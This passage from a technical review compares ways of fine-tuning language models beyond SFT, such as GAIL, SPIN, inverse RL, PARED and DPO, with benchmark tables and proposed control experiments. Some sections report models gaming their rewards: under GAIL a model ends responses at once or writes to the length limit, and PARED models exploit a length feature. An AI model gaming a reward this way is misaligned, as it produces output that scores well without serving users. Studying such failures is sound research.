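GSM8K and XSUM mostly have one demonstration per prompt, so in theory the penalty need not change the best policy on these datasets. If the gains are real, they probably come from shared parameters or from the path training takes.

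### What the penalty costs

The table gives the time per update in milliseconds.

| Model | SFT | With the penalty | Extra time to sample the model's own text |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 189 | 196 | 443 |
| T5-large | 422 | 606 | 1,345 |
| T5-XL | 1,031 | 1,355 | 1,823 |

Training with the penalty took 4% longer for the smallest model, 44% longer for the middle one and 31% longer for the largest, partly because the batches were larger than those for SFT. Adding the model's own samples made each update take three to five times as long as in SFT. For T5-base on GSM8K, those samples hardly improved accuracy but made the outputs considerably more varied.

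No one seems to have directly replicated the experiment on a larger model. In the closest later test, Wang, Cheng and colleagues tried a related squared loss on models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### A separately learned reward for a chat model

Wulfmeier and colleagues also tested an older way of learning a separate reward, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). It trains a network to distinguish demonstrations from the model's text and rewards the model when that network mistakes its text for a demonstration. The method was hard to stabilise. With negative rewards, the model could avoid further penalties by ending its response at once, and with positive rewards it often wrote until it reached the length limit. Adding the SFT loss helped, and T5 had to go through SFT before GAIL training.

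Later work on separately learned rewards also starts from SFT models. Zeng, Liu and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained by SFT on UltraChat, then ran two rounds of IRL with a separate reward network. Zeng, Viano and colleagues present the same results in their 2026 article. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, and answers are scored out of ten.

| Model | First turn | Second turn | Average |
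|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model at the start | 5.66 | 5.09 | 5.37 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 6.75 | 5.56 | 6.16 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 3.18 | 3.41 | 3.29 |
| IRL, round 1 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| IRL, round 2 | 7.01 | 6.19 | 6.60 |

After one round, SPIN achieved most of IRL's gain without a separate reward network. The two methods were level on the first turn, and IRL was ahead on the second turn. The large difference appeared in round 2, when IRL improved again and SPIN's performance collapsed.

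SPIN does not always cause that collapse. Li, Li and colleagues ran two rounds of SPIN on another 7-billion-parameter SFT model, and its average on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks for knowledge and reasoning, rose from 59.48 to 60.32 and then to 61.02. In Zeng, Liu and colleagues' experiment, the leaderboard average after two rounds of SPIN was 59.84, slightly below their model's starting average, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 39.9% to 24.8%. Part of IRL's lead over SPIN in round 2 may therefore be due to the SPIN settings used in that experiment.

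IRL raised the leaderboard average from 60.03 to 62.76. More than half of the increase came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The score on that benchmark rose from 43.0% to 53.3%, while the average of the other five rose by 1.2 points. Mathematics improved by 1.4 points, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 1.6. So IRL changed how the model answers more than what it knows, which is unsurprising for training on dialogue.

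### Learning from a demonstrator that had a reward

In their other experiment, Zeng, Liu and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using demonstrations from a 6.9-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o rated the small model's summaries above the larger model's in 24% of comparisons after SFT and 33% after IRL.

The gain is substantial, but this demonstrator suits IRL unusually well. It had been trained with RL on a reward learned from human preferences, with a term that kept it close to a reference model, so IRL's assumption that the demonstrator is soft-optimal for some reward was roughly true by design. Few human writers fit that assumption as closely. The experiment also shows that IRL can work without a new preference dataset, but it doesn't show that IRL can work without human preferences, since the demonstrations already reflected them.

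SFT also used only the 10,000 prompts with demonstrations, while IRL could also use the rest of the Reddit dataset. A fairer baseline would use the larger model to generate summaries for more of the remaining prompts, then train the small model on them with SFT. That would show whether IRL makes better use of the demonstrations or mainly benefits from training on more posts.

### Continued fine-tuning as a control

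Zeng, Liu and colleagues compare their IRL models with the SFT model that IRL training started from, so the IRL models had more training. They do not report results for a model given SFT for the same additional time.

Li, Li and colleagues did include such a control for a smaller model, Pythia-1.4B. They compared two more epochs of SFT with SPIN and with their own variant of SPIN, which samples new responses more often. The leaderboard average was 37.27 before this extra training and did not change after SFT. SPIN scored 37.35 in its first round and 37.18 in its second, and the variant scored 37.69 with its best sampling schedule. These differences are all small, and even the largest, a gain of 0.42 points for the best of several settings, could easily be chance.

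For the 7-billion-parameter model, the best schedule scored 61.03, almost exactly the same as two rounds of SPIN. Li, Li and colleagues did not run continued SFT on that model because earlier work had found it worsened performance. The other schedules scored between 59.85 and 60.71, so scores differed more between schedules than between the best schedule and SPIN.

Another experiment tested a separate reward network on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of responses that people judged for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both SFT and the reward-learning method trained on the 10,000 demonstrations that a public reward model scored highest. The reward-learning method produced responses with higher average scores. Using the same data for both methods is a strength, but the same public reward model also scored the results, so the test may favour whatever that model happens to score highly.

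### A reward with a few readable features

Wiliński and colleagues ran more controls in their 2026 experiments with PARED, the method whose reward depends on eight features of a response. The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5-3B against the original instruction-tuned model, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash and excluding ties. All the trained models used the same 4,000 prompts, and all except the one trained only on ratings also used the demonstrations for those prompts.

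| Method | Starting from the original model (%) | Starting after SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | – |
| DPO, demonstrations against the model's own responses | 46.9 | 82.0 |
| RL on helpfulness and harmlessness ratings alone | 72.4 | 73.8 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 85.8 |
| PARED with a frozen reward | 67.0 | 58.1 |
| PARED without the length feature | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| PARED without length and with a frozen reward | 83.2 | 83.7 |

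The standard version of PARED improved the SFT model by almost seven points. DPO, which used no separate reward, gained three. The 95% intervals for PARED (83.0 to 88.2) and DPO (78.9 to 84.7) overlap slightly. These intervals account for the limited number of test prompts but not for variation between training runs.

RL on the ratings alone made the SFT model worse, so the outside scoring model does not explain the gain by itself in this setting. The demonstrations helped determine how to use its ratings. With Gemma 3-4B, PARED raised the win rate from 50.1% after SFT to 61.8%, but RL on the ratings alone reached 75.9%.

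The choice of reward features mattered more than most of the differences between methods. Without SFT, removing length from the reward raised PARED's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6%, above SFT's, and made retraining the reward almost unnecessary. Retraining had helped mainly by stopping the model from exploiting length, a flaw in this particular reward, so its benefit is not a general test of optimality.

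With 500 demonstrations, SFT alone won 57.9% of comparisons, while PARED won 64.6% without SFT and 65.5% after it. On a different set of prompts, from UltraFeedback, SFT alone won 56.1%, while PARED won 71.7% without SFT and 66.6% after it. These results suggest that a reward with few features can be especially useful when SFT has little data or works poorly.

The results do not show that PARED imitates the demonstrations better. In the runs that started after SFT, the judge preferred the model's responses even though the model had moved further from the demonstrations on the features that the reward measured. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may favour certain styles or longer answers.

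### How much a better SFT baseline can change

Any gain over SFT depends on how well the developer ran SFT. Wang and colleagues tested this by training Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on UltraChat and changing only the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. They lowered it from the usual 0.00002 to 0.000001 for Mistral and 0.000005 for Llama. They then trained both versions of each model with DPO, using the same settings. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

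| Model | Usual learning rate (%) | Lower learning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, after SFT | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Mistral, after SFT and DPO | 15.6 | 21.5 |
| Llama, after SFT | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Llama, after SFT and DPO | 17.3 | 19.4 |

With the lower learning rate, the SFT models barely improved, but Mistral gained almost six points after DPO, as much as many of the gains other papers credit to a new objective. But when Wang and colleagues replaced DPO with SimPO, another preference-training method, the lower learning rate reduced Mistral's win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user prompts, from 22.6% to 14.9%.

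A better learning rate probably does not explain all of Zeng, Liu and colleagues' result. Their model also came from Mistral-7B and UltraChat, and IRL raised its MT-Bench score by 1.23 points. Lowering the learning rate raised the MT-Bench score of Wang and colleagues' Mistral SFT model by about 0.3 points. The scores are not strictly comparable because the judges may differ, but they suggest that tuning the learning rate could account for perhaps a quarter of the gain.

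### A squared loss on larger models

Wang and colleagues also changed the SFT loss. One version used the χ² divergence, which gives a squared penalty like Wulfmeier and colleagues' but applies it to a reward measured relative to the base model. They compared against SFT with the lower learning rate, which was the stronger baseline.

| Model | SFT (%) | Squared loss (%) | SFT, then DPO (%) | Squared loss, then DPO (%) |
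|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 6.3 | 5.1 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 6.7 | 6.2 | 21.5 | 23.1 |

On AlpacaEval 2, the squared loss produced models with lower length-controlled win rates before DPO but slightly higher ones after it. A loss based on another divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, followed the same pattern, with win rates of 19.6% for Llama and 23.6% for Mistral after DPO. On MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, however, DPO after either new loss gave lower scores than DPO after SFT.

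Wang and colleagues attribute the gains to the pull towards the base model, which these losses preserve but plain SFT drops. This explanation differs from reward consistency and fits the learning-rate experiment, where smaller updates also kept the model closer to its starting point.

If the code used the formula printed for the squared loss, that could explain why the models were weaker before DPO. For a response, let u be log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus the value of the prompt minus the value at the end. The paper gives the quantity to maximise as u − u²/4, which is largest when u = 2. Adding a constant to all the logits at the prompt raises the value there, so it can bring u to 2 without changing any of the model's probabilities. The loss would then put less pressure on the model to fit the demonstrations than intended. The paper's theorem instead subtracts the value of the prompt, which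 would keep a separate log-probability term and prevent this.

### Training on the model's own responses

SPIN, IRL and PARED all train a model on text it has generated, which plain SFT does not do. This difference could explain much of their advantage over SFT, whether or not a reward model constrains the policy.

The first round of SPIN supports this explanation, since it gained 0.79 points on MT-Bench, compared with 0.96 for IRL. The DPO results in the PARED experiments also support it. Li, Vu and colleagues also improved SFT models by RL on a difference between two checkpoints' log-probabilities, so this kind of improvement doesn't require a separately trained reward network.

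The explanation does not apply to the penalty, because the penalty's main results used no text generated by the model. The main alternative explanations for those results are more stable training and a preference for diversity. A different learning rate or stopping point for SFT might also have reduced the gap, although the consistent gain in translation makes it less likely that these settings explain all of it.

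### The comparison that would isolate the reward

A test of the penalty should remove its link to a reward and keep everything else the same. One could train two models from the same checkpoint, with the same data and number of updates. The first would use the ordinary penalty, which compares a token's logit with the value of the text that follows. The second would compare the logit with the value of a randomly chosen prefix from another demonstration. Its squared penalty would still limit the size of the logits, but the penalised quantity would no longer be a reward. If both models improved equally over a well-tuned SFT model, reward consistency would not be the cause.

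For the optimality constraint, both models should also train on the same prompts with the same RL algorithm and the same number of their own samples. One would use a separate reward network, and the other would use a reward computed from log-probabilities and fitted to the same pairs of demonstrations and samples. The second kind of reward excludes no policy that the model can represent. Any consistent difference between these two models would then come from the kind of reward the method allows. A third model should get further SFT for the same computing time, with its own best learning rate and stopping point.

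Nobody appears to have published either experiment. Swamy and colleagues ran similar controls for preference data, but not for demonstrations. Wulfmeier and colleagues' entropy bonus controls for one form of diversity, but doesn't show whether the penalty needs to be linked to a reward. For the constraint, the closest comparison is with DPO in the PARED experiments, because DPO uses the same demonstrations and also learns from the model's responses. But DPO trained on saved responses while PARED generated new ones, and DPO had no access to the outside scoring model that supplies two of PARED's features.
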